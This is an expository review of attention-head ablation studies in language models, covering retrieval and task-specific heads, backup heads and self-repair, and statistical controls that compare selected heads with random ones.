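Gema and colleagues tested six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.1 families. They identified the heads using one set of trials from NoLiMa, a benchmark whose answers depend on the needle's meaning, and measured the damage from disabling them on 800 other trials. To disable a head, they replaced its query with its average query over 50 trials, so that the question could no longer guide where the head attended. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference answer. Qwen3 8B scored 0.401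 with all 1,152 heads working.

| How the team chose the heads | Score without top 5 | Score without top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Wu and colleagues' score, literal needles | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Wu and colleagues' score, NoLiMa needles | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Removing random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402, however many were removed. Removing the 50 LOCOS heads, 4% of the total, destroyed this ability, but removing just the top five caused only a fifth of the loss. By this measure, the signal sits in a few dozen heads. The score also fell to nearly zero in four of the other five models, and to 0.077 in Qwen3 32B.

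The choice of scoring method made less difference in some models than in Qwen3 8B. To test whether a head's output matters or only its attention to the needle, Gema and colleagues built a version of LOCOS that uses only the attention weights. Removing the top 50 heads it identified lowered Qwen3 8B's score to 0.148, a much larger loss than with either version of the older method. In two models, the attention-only version did about as well as LOCOS. In Gemma 3 27B it did better: removing its top 20 heads lowered the model's score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the LOCOS heads. So LOCOS finds influential heads more reliably, but its top-ranked heads are not always the most important ones.

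This test may be circular because LOCOS selects heads that raise the correct answer's logit, and removing such heads lowers that logit whether or not they retrieve anything. As a check, Gema and colleagues removed the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as also contributing strongly to the correct answer, but mostly from outside the needle. Performance stayed near normal. However, a head can also score negative because it reads the needle and lowers the correct answer's logit. In the 2,020-token example, a contribution of −1.25 from the needle is enough for a score of −1.25, while a head that takes nothing from the needle would need a contribution of 125 from the rest of the text to get the same score. If many of the 50 heads lower the correct answer's logit, removing them would not be expected to hurt performance, and the check would show little about circularity.

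The tests of specificity are better than in most studies. Gema and colleagues disabled the same heads and gave the models three tasks with no passage to read: matching cities to countries, answering 100 popular trivia questions, and adding or subtracting two numbers. They combined the results in a dissociation score:

DS(k) = (relative loss on NoLiMa) − (relative loss on the three other tasks)

where k is the number of heads removed. A score of 1 would mean that retrieval is gone and everything else is intact. The LOCOS heads had the highest peak in all six models, and accuracy on the other tasks stayed near normal. For these models, then, the heads that read a fact from its meaning in the prompt are largely separate from whatever the models need to recall a well-known fact.

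This doesn't fully agree with Kahardipraja and colleagues, who found that removing their "in-context heads" also hurt answers from memory. The disagreement could come from which heads were removed. LOCOS credits a head only for what it takes from the needle, which should exclude most heads that process the question, and Kahardipraja and colleagues suspected those heads of causing the overlap.

Input length confounds the contrast with recall, though. The recall and arithmetic tasks are short questions, while the NoLiMa trials used to find the heads had contexts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, so a head that helps with any long input would look like a retrieval head. Placing a long irrelevant text before a question that the model can answer from memory would test for this. The dissociation score also averages the three tasks, so it could understate a fall in one of them.

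The same heads matter for other kinds of retrieval. Removing them made five of the six models worse at copying a literal answer from the needle, though the effect was smaller than on answering from its meaning. In Qwen3 8B, removing the 50 heads lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, where the model has to combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, where it has to track objects as they move through a story. Removing random heads changed accuracy by more than 0.05 in only one of twelve combinations of model and benchmark. But removing the LOCOS heads caused the largest drop in only six of the twelve. On MuSiQue, removing the literal-copying heads lowered accuracy more in both Gemma models and in OLMo.

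The results also apply more to the group of heads than to each head alone. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching instead, the top ten shared only two heads with the LOCOS top ten in Qwen3 8B and three in Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that the heads in the set work collectively and that one should not assume each is important individually.

In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) disabled only part of each retrieval head. Models with rotary position embeddings (RoPE) encode position by rotating pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, and some pairs rotate more slowly than others. Setting 32 slowly rotating entries out of 128 to zero in the retrieval heads cut recall of information in the prompt from 1.00 to 0.18. Zeroing 32 random entries instead left recall at 0.98, and zeroing the slow entries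 in other heads from the same layers had no effect. The drop in recall is therefore probably specific to the retrieval heads, rather than something that damage to any heads at that depth would cause.

### Skills that depend on five heads

Bair and colleagues found some of the largest losses from knocking out the fewest heads. They studied mathematics, coding, swearing and rhyming in six Llama and Qwen models. They deliberately chose skills that do not rest only on factual knowledge, so their main results are not evidence about where facts are. The study is still important here because they tested unrelated tasks in every model and used an efficient search that others could apply to facts.

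Testing each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B separately takes 1,024 evaluations, and a greedy search, which repeats the whole round after each chosen head, takes 5,120 to find five. Bair and colleagues instead disabled many random heads at once. For mathematics in this model, they ran 100 evaluations on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and disabled a different 2% of the heads each time. Each run thus removed about 20 heads, and each head was out of action in about two of the 100 runs. They then modelled accuracy in run i as

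yᵢ = β₀ + Σⱼ Φᵢⱼ xⱼ + εᵢ

Here Φᵢⱼ is 1 if the run disabled head j and 0 otherwise, xⱼ is the effect of losing that head, β₀ is the normal accuracy, and εᵢ covers everything that the model leaves out. With 100 equations and 1,024 unknown effects, infinitely many solutions fit. The team picked one with the Lasso, a form of regression that minimises

(1 / 2M) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼ xⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|

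where M is the number of runs. The penalty on absolute values sets most effects to exactly zero, unlike the squared penalty in ridge regression, which only shrinks them. The five heads with the most negative effects become the candidates.

The method assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few heads matter for the task. If hundreds mattered a little, 100 runs could not recover their effects, and the Lasso would still return a short list. Evidence of sparsity therefore has to come from the damage caused by removing the listed heads. The method also assumes additivity, meaning that the damage from disabling several heads is roughly the sum of the damage from disabling each alone. This fails for redundant heads. With 2% of heads disabled at random, both members of a redundant pair are missing in only about one run in 2,500, so the search is likely to find heads without a backup and to miss work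 that several heads share.

That damage was often severe. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after removing five heads, averaged over three repetitions. MBPP is a set of short Python problems. "General loss" is the average drop, in percentage points, on four benchmarks of common sense, reading, science and general knowledge.

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | General loss | MBPP before | MBPP after | General loss |
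|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 32.2 | 25.3 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7 | 24.8 | 1.3 | 46.2 | 35.8 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5 | 37.8 | 1.0 | 58.4 | 46.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.5 | 31.9 | 0.7 | 53.6 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.6 | 22.1 | 1.0 | 37.6 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 45.8 | 22.5 | 0.2 | 36.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 6 points on average, while removing the selected heads lowered it by about 41. Replacing the selected heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros still lowered accuracy by 36 points, so zeroing itself does not explain most of the loss. Removing the mathematics heads found with GSM8K also lowered accuracy on plain arithmetic by 60 points, and removing those found with arithmetic lowered GSM8K accuracy by 37 points.

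In Llama 3.1 8B, two heads account for most of this effect. Removing only L16H21 and L15H13 lowered GSM8K accuracy by 35 points, and all four search methods the team compared found both. Nikankin and colleagues had independently linked them to arithmetic in 2024, reporting that L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a sum and L15H13 to the second. The case for localization is much stronger when different methods and tasks lead to the same heads, and those heads have a plausible function, than when it rests on a drop in accuracy alone.

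The rest of the list is less reliable. Bair and colleagues compared their top five heads for GSM8K with the top five found by testing every head separately. On average, only a third matched after 100 runs and about half after 300. For coding in Llama 3.1 8B, their four search methods agreed on only one head, L24H31. A list of five "coding heads" could therefore include several heads that matter little.

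The low general losses in the table are partly a result of how the heads were selected. The search sometimes found heads like L1H29, which Bair and colleagues call universal heads, and the team filtered them out before studying the task-specific ones. This is reasonable if the aim is to find specialised heads, but it means the low losses don't show that everything mathematics depends on is separate from other abilities. The averages can also hide larger drops on individual benchmarks. Knocking out the coding heads of Qwen2.5 7B lowered the general benchmark average by 3.7 points, but accuracy on one of those benchmarks, the common-sense test HellaSwag, fell from 80.4% to 71.3%.

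Bair and colleagues call the task-specific heads "necessary, but not sufficient". A model that can't attend properly to the numbers in a problem will get it wrong even if other components carry out all the later steps of the calculation. The large losses from knocking out these heads therefore show that the computation passes through a few heads at some point, but many other components could still perform most of it.

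The same search found much smaller effects on WMDP, which tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and computer security. Removing five heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 72.0% on biology, from 53.2% to 50.0% on chemistry and from 45.9% to 43.3% on security. No search method produced a large drop. This is some evidence that the knowledge behind these answers does not depend on a few heads in this model, although the result would be the same if other heads compensated for the ones removed.

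In Llama 3.2 3B, one of the smaller Llama models, disabling the head L0H14 lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 60.4% to 23.7%, about what guessing would give. WMDP scores fell similarly. But the model lost only 1.3 points on GSM8K and none on ARC Challenge, which also tests science knowledge. Bair and colleagues therefore suspect that the head handles a question format that MMLU and WMDP share. A study that measured knowledge only through this format could easily mistake such a head for one that stores facts, as it could with the Chinchilla heads that copy the answer letter.

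### Heads for a user's tastes

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues claim that user preference also depends on a small set of heads. They worked with Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and Mistral 7B. Each example consists of a task x, such as writing a headline for an article, a profile u of the user's earlier texts, and a reference text y that matches the user. The loss L is the average negative log-probability per token that the model assigns to y. A head's Preference Contribution Score is the average increase in loss when the head is masked:

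PCS(h) = average of [ L(without h; x, u, y) − L(with h; x, u, y) ]

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues compute this for every head and keep the top K.

The score is hard to interpret because the profile is present on both sides of the subtraction. A head that helps with grammar, or with reading the article, also makes the reference text more probable. A universal head like L1H29 should score very high, since the model can hardly write anything without it. The score measures how important a head is for predicting the reference text, and only part of that importance may relate to the user.

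A baseline without the profile would separate the two. One would measure the increase in loss again with the profile removed and subtract it:

PCS*(h) = PCS(h) with profile − PCS(h) without profile

Suppose masking head A raises the loss by 0.30 with or without the profile, while masking head B raises it by 0.05 with the profile and not at all without it. The published score includes no comparison with a baseline prompt, so it ranks A far above B. Subtracting the increase without the profile corrects the score to 0 for A and 0.05 for B, so only B is a candidate for personalisation. Another user's profile would be an even better baseline than no profile, because it would keep the prompt's length and format the same.

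When Zhang, Yuan and colleagues made a separate list of heads for each user, the lists had almost no heads in common. This could count against the objection that the score mainly picks out generally important heads, since those should appear on every user's list. But noisy scores would also produce little overlap, because two random sets of 20 heads from 1,024 usually share none. A better test would split each user's texts in half, make a list from each half and check whether lists from the same user agree better than lists from different users. The paper does report that the lists are stable as K grows, but this is a weaker test because the top 10 heads are always among the top 20 if both come from the same ranking.

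The comparison with random heads is also hard to assess because Zhang, Yuan and colleagues give no figures for their claim that random heads "consistently" gave worse results across tasks. Their heat maps show a sparse pattern for the selected heads and a diffuse one for random selections, but this follows from how they made the selections. They also don't test whether masking the Preference Heads harms tasks unrelated to the user, so there is no direct evidence that the effect is specific to user-related tasks.

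Most of the quantitative evidence is about the usefulness of their personalisation method, which computes the logits for each token as

(1 + γ) · (logits with all heads) − γ · (logits without the Preference Heads)

where γ sets the strength of personalisation. They compared it with three other methods that contrast two sets of logits, on tasks from the personalisation benchmark LaMP. It did well on some of them. On headlines with Mistral 7B, it scored 0.154 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the user's own headline, compared with 0.136 for the best alternative. On movie tagging with Qwen2 7B, its accuracy was 39%, compared with 24%. But on titles of scholarly papers it had the lowest ROUGE-1 score of the four methods in all three models.

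DeCoRe, a competing method, makes the same kind of contrast using retrieval heads, which are not chosen for their connection to a user's taste. It beat the Preference Heads on scholarly titles in all three models, for example by 0.401 to 0.324 in Llama 3 8B. On this task at least, a useful contrast did not require heads that carry user preference. Retrieval heads may suit this task because the model has to read the user's earlier titles from the prompt.

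The human evaluation is also inconclusive. For 100 headlines, annotators judged which of two candidates better matched the user's profile. They preferred the Preference Heads method in 40% of cases and a method that contrasts predictions with and without context in 34%. If the 74 decisions for one side or the other were random, each method would win about 37, give or take about 4, so 40 wins could easily be due to chance.

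## Redundancy, self-repair and heads that work against the answer

Rankings such as the Preference Contribution Score come from masking one head at a time. This can underestimate a head's contribution when other heads make up for its loss, or overestimate it when heads depend on one another. The table compares three groups of heads, each of which supplies a model's entire 4-logit margin for "Italy" over "Spain".

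| Heads behind the margin of 4 | Loss from removing one head | Sum of single losses | Loss from removing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten heads that add 0.4 each | 0.4 for each head | 4 | 4 |
| A main head, and a backup that restores 3 | 1 for the main head, 0 for the backup | 1 | 4 |
| Two heads that work only together | 4 for each head | 8 | 4 |

Ranking heads by the loss from removing each one alone would put the pair far above the others and miss the backup entirely. The sum of these single losses should therefore be compared with the loss from removing the heads together. If the two are equal, the heads' effects are likely additive. A smaller sum suggests redundancy, and a larger sum suggests that the heads need one another.

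This rule can fail when a group contains both kinds of dependence, because the two deviations may cancel. It also has to be applied to the margin rather than accuracy, because the ten additive heads would look redundant if measured by accuracy. Removing one of them leaves a margin of 3.6, so the model still answers "Italy" and accuracy doesn't change, but removing all ten leaves no preference.

### Backup heads

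The best-known example of redundancy comes from sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 heads. Three of them, the "name movers", attend from the last position to the right name and copy it to the output. When the team knocked out all three together, the model's margin for the right name over the other fell by only 5%.

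When Wang and colleagues knocked out the name mover heads, eight other heads took over much of their function. They called these heads backup name movers. They describe the cut-off for including heads in this group as arbitrary, and only four of the eight closely resembled name movers before the knockout.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the measurements needed to apply the sum rule. Removing the three name movers reduced a margin of 2.57 by 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects, which is clear evidence of redundancy.

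Gong and colleagues also prove that no score based only on each head's behaviour in the intact model can always tell a backup from an irrelevant head. Their method therefore measures every candidate head u twice:

growth(u) = effect of removing u once the main heads are gone − effect of removing u from the intact model

In the toy case, the backup head scores 3 − 0 = 3 and an irrelevant head scores 0. On GPT-2 small, ranking heads by this score separated the eight known backups from the other candidates with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score taken from the intact model.

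The team also checked whether any comparable damage would expose the same backup heads. They drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much removing them hurt task performance and changed the output. When they removed these sets instead, the AUC averaged 0.40, no better than guessing. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. The method's main limitation is that a researcher must already know the main heads.

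The reason models have backups is less clear. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, suggest that several heads can do the same job and that the earliest one to do it produces a signal that the job is done. They note that the backup heads also move names in ordinary text. When they fed these heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names. If their hypothesis is right, "backup" describes what a head does in one kind of sentence rather than a permanent role. They also mention evidence against the hypothesis, such as heads for more basic tasks that don't seem to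 have replacements.

### How much of the loss models repair

McGrath and colleagues disabled whole attention layers of a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts. In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more to the model's top answer. Later MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in that logit. The team named the increased contribution from other attention layers the Hydra effect. Each layer contains many attention heads, so the 70% figure doesn't measure how well a model compensates for losing a single head.

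Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia 1B. They defined

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but on average it was incomplete. The amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

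Self-repair is incomplete, and Rushing and Nanda argue that a few heads usually matter so much more than the rest that knockout studies can still identify them after they lose part of their measured effect. These studies are more likely to misclassify heads whose effects are close to the cut-off.

Some of this repair doesn't involve any other head. The factor S by which the final normalisation step divides the residual stream is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. If no other component responds, the logit changes by

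(S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. Rescaling the full logit adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and removing the head subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. More than half of the head's contribution seems to have been restored, although no other component compensated for its removal.

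Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they treat as a rough indication. Two newer studies find much less. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) finds that final normalisation contributes at most 0.21 logits in GPT-2 XL. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute to normalisation at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. The choice of metric may explain part of the gap, because both newer studies measure margins between answers. Scaling by 1.02 adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 but only 0.08 to a margin of 4.

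### Heads that lower the right answer

Apparent repair can also come from components that were already working against the answer. Wang and colleagues found two such heads, L10H7 and L11H10, which attend to the right name and lower its logit. The same two heads later appeared in the GPT-2 experiments on "iPhone was developed by Google". Wang and colleagues speculate that such heads make the model less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

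Removing the name movers made these heads suppress the correct name less, and L10H7 even began to promote it. Later work found that one head in GPT-2 small suppresses whatever token the model is predicting. Such a head suppresses "Mary" less when the residual stream contains less support for that name.

This can also mislead someone using the sum rule. Suppose a main head adds 5 to the margin and a second head responds by subtracting 1, leaving 4. Removing the main head also stops the second from subtracting, so the loss is 4. Removing only the second head raises the margin by 1, a loss of −1. The single losses sum to 3 and the joint loss is 4, as if the heads were partly redundant, but neither can replace the other. A shortfall in the sum shows that heads interact, but finding out how requires examining each head's own contribution.

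Individual neurons in MLP layers can also compensate for a removed head. When Rushing and Nanda removed a head from Llama 7B, a single neuron restored 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved changed from prompt to prompt. In a similar test on Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that what looks like self-repair is generally a standing counterweight. They gave four models pairs of true and false statements and measured the margin between "True" and "False" answers. Instead of deleting a component that carried the verdict, they varied its signal by a dose λ, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 substitutes the signal from the opposite statement. The contribution of a later unit r to the margin followed a straight line:

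contribution of r = ownᵣ + γᵣ · λ

A unit with a negative slope γᵣ is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the main signal weakens. A backup unit's contribution would instead stay flat until the main signal failed, then jump. Of the 81 later units that the main signal could reach, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at the half doses with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

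The two accounts can predict the same result. If own is 3 and γ is −3, the unit contributes nothing at λ = 1 and 3 at λ = 0, exactly like the backup in the toy case. Comparing only the intact model with the damaged one therefore can't distinguish a gradual response from a switch. The proportion of counterweights may be quite different outside the main experiment, because its units are mostly neurons and other directions inside components, and the team chose them for their links to words about truth. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the team could test on the name task followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

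### Knockouts that improve performance

If some heads work against the right answer, removing them should sometimes help. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for such heads in three models with about 3 billion parameters. For each model and task, they zeroed every head one at a time on one set of questions and kept the ten most promising. They then tried all pairs and triples of the ten, picked the best set and measured its effect on new questions. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

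| Model | Arithmetic | BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | HellaSwag (common sense) | MBPP (Python problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 13.10 | 2.35 | 1.29 | 1.60 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.40 | 2.14 | 1.63 | 1.80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.30 | 2.54 | 2.14 | 5.20 |

All twelve results are gains on questions not used in the search, so the overall effect is unlikely to be due to chance, though some of the individual gains could be. For example, SmolLM3's gain of 1.60 points on MBPP is 8 of 500 problems. If the knockout changed the outcome on 50 problems at random, a net gain or loss of about 7 would be typical. The main results also don't compare the chosen heads with random ones, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much the chosen heads depend on the questions used to find them.

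Nguyen and colleagues offer a possible explanation for how successful training could produce a head that works against the answer. Suppose two tasks share an input, and the best weight on it is 0 for task A and 2 for task B. Training on both settles on the best compromise, a weight of 1, which gives each task a squared error of 1. In a simplified attention model with three heads, they prove that training from small random weights concentrates this shared weight in one head. With probability 4/9, that head carries nothing else that either task needs. In that case, removing it lowers the error on task A from 1 to 0 and raises the error on task B from 1 to 4.

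Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that this explains the gains in real models. If it did, the same knockouts should harm some other task, but the main results cover only the task each knockout was meant to improve. An improvement also doesn't show what the removed heads were doing. They might have lowered the right answer's score directly or interfered with an earlier step of the calculation.

### Several routes to the same fact

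Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked how many ways a model can retrieve a fact. Their paper, *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, was published at the computational linguistics conference ACL. For each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they used 2,000 prompts that the model answered correctly. They examined the layers that process the subject's name, such as "Angela Merkel" in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

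The procedure has three steps:

1. **Find where processing can stop.** The team copied the subject's residual stream at one layer into all later layers. The earliest layer at which the model still answered "German" marked the end of the path.
2. **Test a selection of layers.** They ran a second prompt about Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English". Back in the Merkel prompt, they passed the output of each selected layer straight to the next selected one and filled the skipped layers with activations from the Gates prompt. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers.
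3. **Search for a short path.** Starting from the name's initial embedding, they jumped to the latest layer that still gave "German" and repeated the search from there. In their illustration, a jump to layer 5 gave "English" but a jump to layer 4 worked, and the next jump reached layer 8.

To look for alternatives, they repeated the search without requiring the path to end at the layer found in step 1. Path lengths in the table count the embedding as a step.

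| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average end of the main path (layer) | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average length of the main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average end of the alternative path (layer) | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

For most facts, the model could reach the answer by at least two sequences of layers. In about a third of prompts, Hochman and colleagues could join the start of the main path to the end of the alternative and still get the right answer. The search tries only a small share of the possible combinations, so it probably missed some paths. "Non-contiguous" describes Qwen's paths better than Llama's, since two thirds of Llama's main paths skip no layers.

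The location of the alternative paths depends partly on the method. When the team filled the skipped layers with the subject's own earlier state instead of activations from the other prompt, the main paths hardly changed. The alternative paths kept roughly the same length but ended later, at layer 17.73 on average in Llama and 20.87 in Qwen.

These results are about layers, not heads, and a path through six layers could depend on a few heads, on many, or mainly on MLPs. The search also covers only the subject's positions, so it can't identify the heads that later move the answer to the end of the prompt.

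Hochman and colleagues do not know whether the model uses the alternative paths in normal runs, and suggest they could be remnants of training. The model might therefore normally recall a fact through a single path, yet still recall it through another when that path is damaged. A small loss after knocking out one component is thus only weak evidence that the component is unimportant, and it doesn't show that the normal computation is redundant.

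### What to put in a head's place

Knockout results also depend on whether zero, an average or the head's output on another prompt (a resampled knockout) takes the place of its normal output. The dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues makes it possible to compare these choices. For a component with value v, it is equivalent to

λ = (v − midpoint) / (half the difference between the true and false values)

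Suppose a component has the value 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. The midpoint is 2 and half the difference is 1, so λ = v − 2 for a true statement.

| Replacement | Value | λ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Another true statement | 3 | 1 |
| Average of a set with 90% true statements | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Average of a set with 50% true statements | 2 | 0 |
| A false statement | 1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

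Only replacing this component's output with its average over a balanced set of prompts removes the signal and nothing else. Replacing it with the output from another prompt may change nothing or reverse the signal, depending on the prompt. An average over an unbalanced set leaves most of the signal in place, so an important component can look irrelevant. Setting the output to zero pushes this component further towards "false" than any false statement does, which can make its effect look larger than it is.

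Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with an average rather than zero, because later components may rely on the head's average output and because they found the results of zeroing noisy. They averaged over sentences with three different names. In every sentence of the original task, one name appears twice, so an average over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated.

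Resampling keeps each replacement realistic, but a single draw is unreliable. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each knockout, and the results still varied widely from prompt to prompt.

Zeroing a head can have the opposite of the expected effect. When Rushing and Nanda zeroed a head in the last layer of Pythia 160M, the right token's logit sometimes rose, even though the head had been raising it. No later attention or MLP layer could have compensated, so the rise must have come from normalisation.

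Nguyen and colleagues found that zeroing heads improved accuracy. Final normalisation can't explain these gains, because scaling every logit by the same factor leaves their order unchanged. But zeroing a head also removes the constant part of its output, so the gains could come from losing that constant or from losing information that varies with the question. Repeating the experiment by replacing each head's output with its average, instead of zero, would show which.

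The same name can refer to different ablation methods. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) "mean-ablates" a head by making it attend equally to every position up to the current one. The head still writes information from the prompt into the residual stream, whereas replacing its output with a fixed average would make it write the same vector for every prompt.

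## Comparing selected heads with random heads

A random-head control repeats an intervention on the same number of heads, picked at random. If this does as much damage as intervening on the selected heads, the original effect is no larger than one would expect from disturbing that many heads.

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) tested a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters on random sequences in which one token appears twice. After the second appearance, the model should predict the token that followed the first, and it did so in 16.1% of cases. Removing six selected heads lowered this to 0.85%, while removing six random heads from the same layers lowered it to 10.6%. So removing any six heads in those layers could account for about 5.5 of the 15 points lost, and the other 10 or so reflect the choice of heads. This split is uncertain because the 10.6% comes from a single random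 set.

### How to build the control

Suppose a researcher screens the heads in Llama 3.1 8B and selects three in layer 14 and two in layer 20. Each control set contains three of the other 29 heads in layer 14 and two of the other 30 in layer 20, which gives about 1.6 million possible sets. The researcher draws many of these at random and applies the same intervention to each, at the same strength and on the same prompts. Excluding the selected heads ensures that no control set overlaps with the set being tested.

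The random set needs as many heads from each layer as the selected set because heads at some depths have larger effects than others. In *Inherited Heads*, Bojro Das gave audio language models a recording of six speakers, asked about one of them, and steered 100 heads towards one speaker's part of the recording. A trial succeeded if the model then described what that speaker talked about. In one model, Ultravox, steering the half of the heads that attended less to the audio succeeded on 85.0% of trials, and steering the other half succeeded on 64.7%. When Das matched the two halves in depth, the rates were 68.7% and 67.7%, so the first gap is not good evidence that heads with high attention to the audio steer badly.

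Matching only the range of layers is a weaker control than matching the number of heads in each layer. Das drew two random sets of 100 heads from within the selected heads' range of layers, and they succeeded on 45.3% and 52.7% of trials. Ten random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set averaged 25.0%, and only two of the ten exceeded 45.3%.

The selected heads should also be tested on prompts that weren't used to select them, because otherwise they have an advantage over random heads. Das selected heads using 50 recordings and ran the main steering tests on others.

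### The rank test

If a researcher draws R random sets and b of them do at least as well as the selected set, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

If a selected set is no better than a random one, it is equally likely to take any of the R + 1 places in a ranking with R random sets. The p-value is the chance that such a set would rank at least as high as the selected set did. If three of 20 random sets match or beat the selected one, p is 4/21, or 0.19. The test makes no assumption about how the random scores are distributed.

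Even if none of the R random sets does as well as the selected heads, p can't fall below 1 / (R + 1). The last column of the table applies to a team that tests 12 selections and so has 12 chances to get a low p-value by chance. The Holm correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11, and so on.

| Random sets | Lowest possible p | Lowest possible p after correcting for 12 tests |
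|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.12 |
| 250 | 0.004 | 0.048 |

Leaving the selected heads out of the draw makes the test somewhat too lenient. In the extreme case, a layer has two heads and the researcher selects one. All 20 controls are then the other head, so a head chosen by coin toss beats them all half the time, although the formula gives p = 0.048. The bias should be small when the selected heads are a small part of their layers.

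A rank also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Das's 100 selected heads in Ultravox succeeded on 99.0% of trials, compared with 66.3% for the best of the ten layer-matched random sets. The p-value is 1/11, or 0.09, and it would be the same if the selected heads had won by a single trial. A paper should therefore report the scores of the random sets as well as the rank.

### How much random sets differ from one another

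Das measured this variation in three audio models. For each model, Das also ranked the heads of a related text-only model on a written version of the speaker task, then divided the audio model's 100 selected heads into those that were also in the text model's top 100 and those that weren't. Das compared each group with five layer-matched random sets of the same size. The table shows the percentage of successful trials, where guessing would give about 17%.

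| Model | Part of the selected set | Selected heads | Five random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 66 shared heads | 97.5 | 7.5, 10.0, 16.7, 18.3, 23.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 34 other heads | 27.5 | 13.3, 14.2, 15.0, 15.8, 15.8 |
| Ultravox | 71 shared heads | 95.0 | 15.0, 20.0, 20.8, 21.7, 40.8 |
| Ultravox | 29 other heads | 38.3 | 0.8, 15.8, 32.5, 38.3, 65.0 |
| SALMONN | 74 shared heads | 77.5 | 6.7, 6.7, 19.2, 24.2, 45.0 |
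| SALMONN | 26 other heads | 59.2 | 3.3, 3.3, 8.3, 30.8, 38.3 |

The five random sets for Ultravox's 29 selected heads have success rates from 0.8% to 65.0%. The selected heads did 48 times as well as the lowest set but much worse than the highest, so a single draw could have supported either conclusion. With all five draws, b is 2 and p is 0.5. The choice of trials can't explain this spread, because with 120 trials a success rate near 30% has a standard error of only about 4 points.

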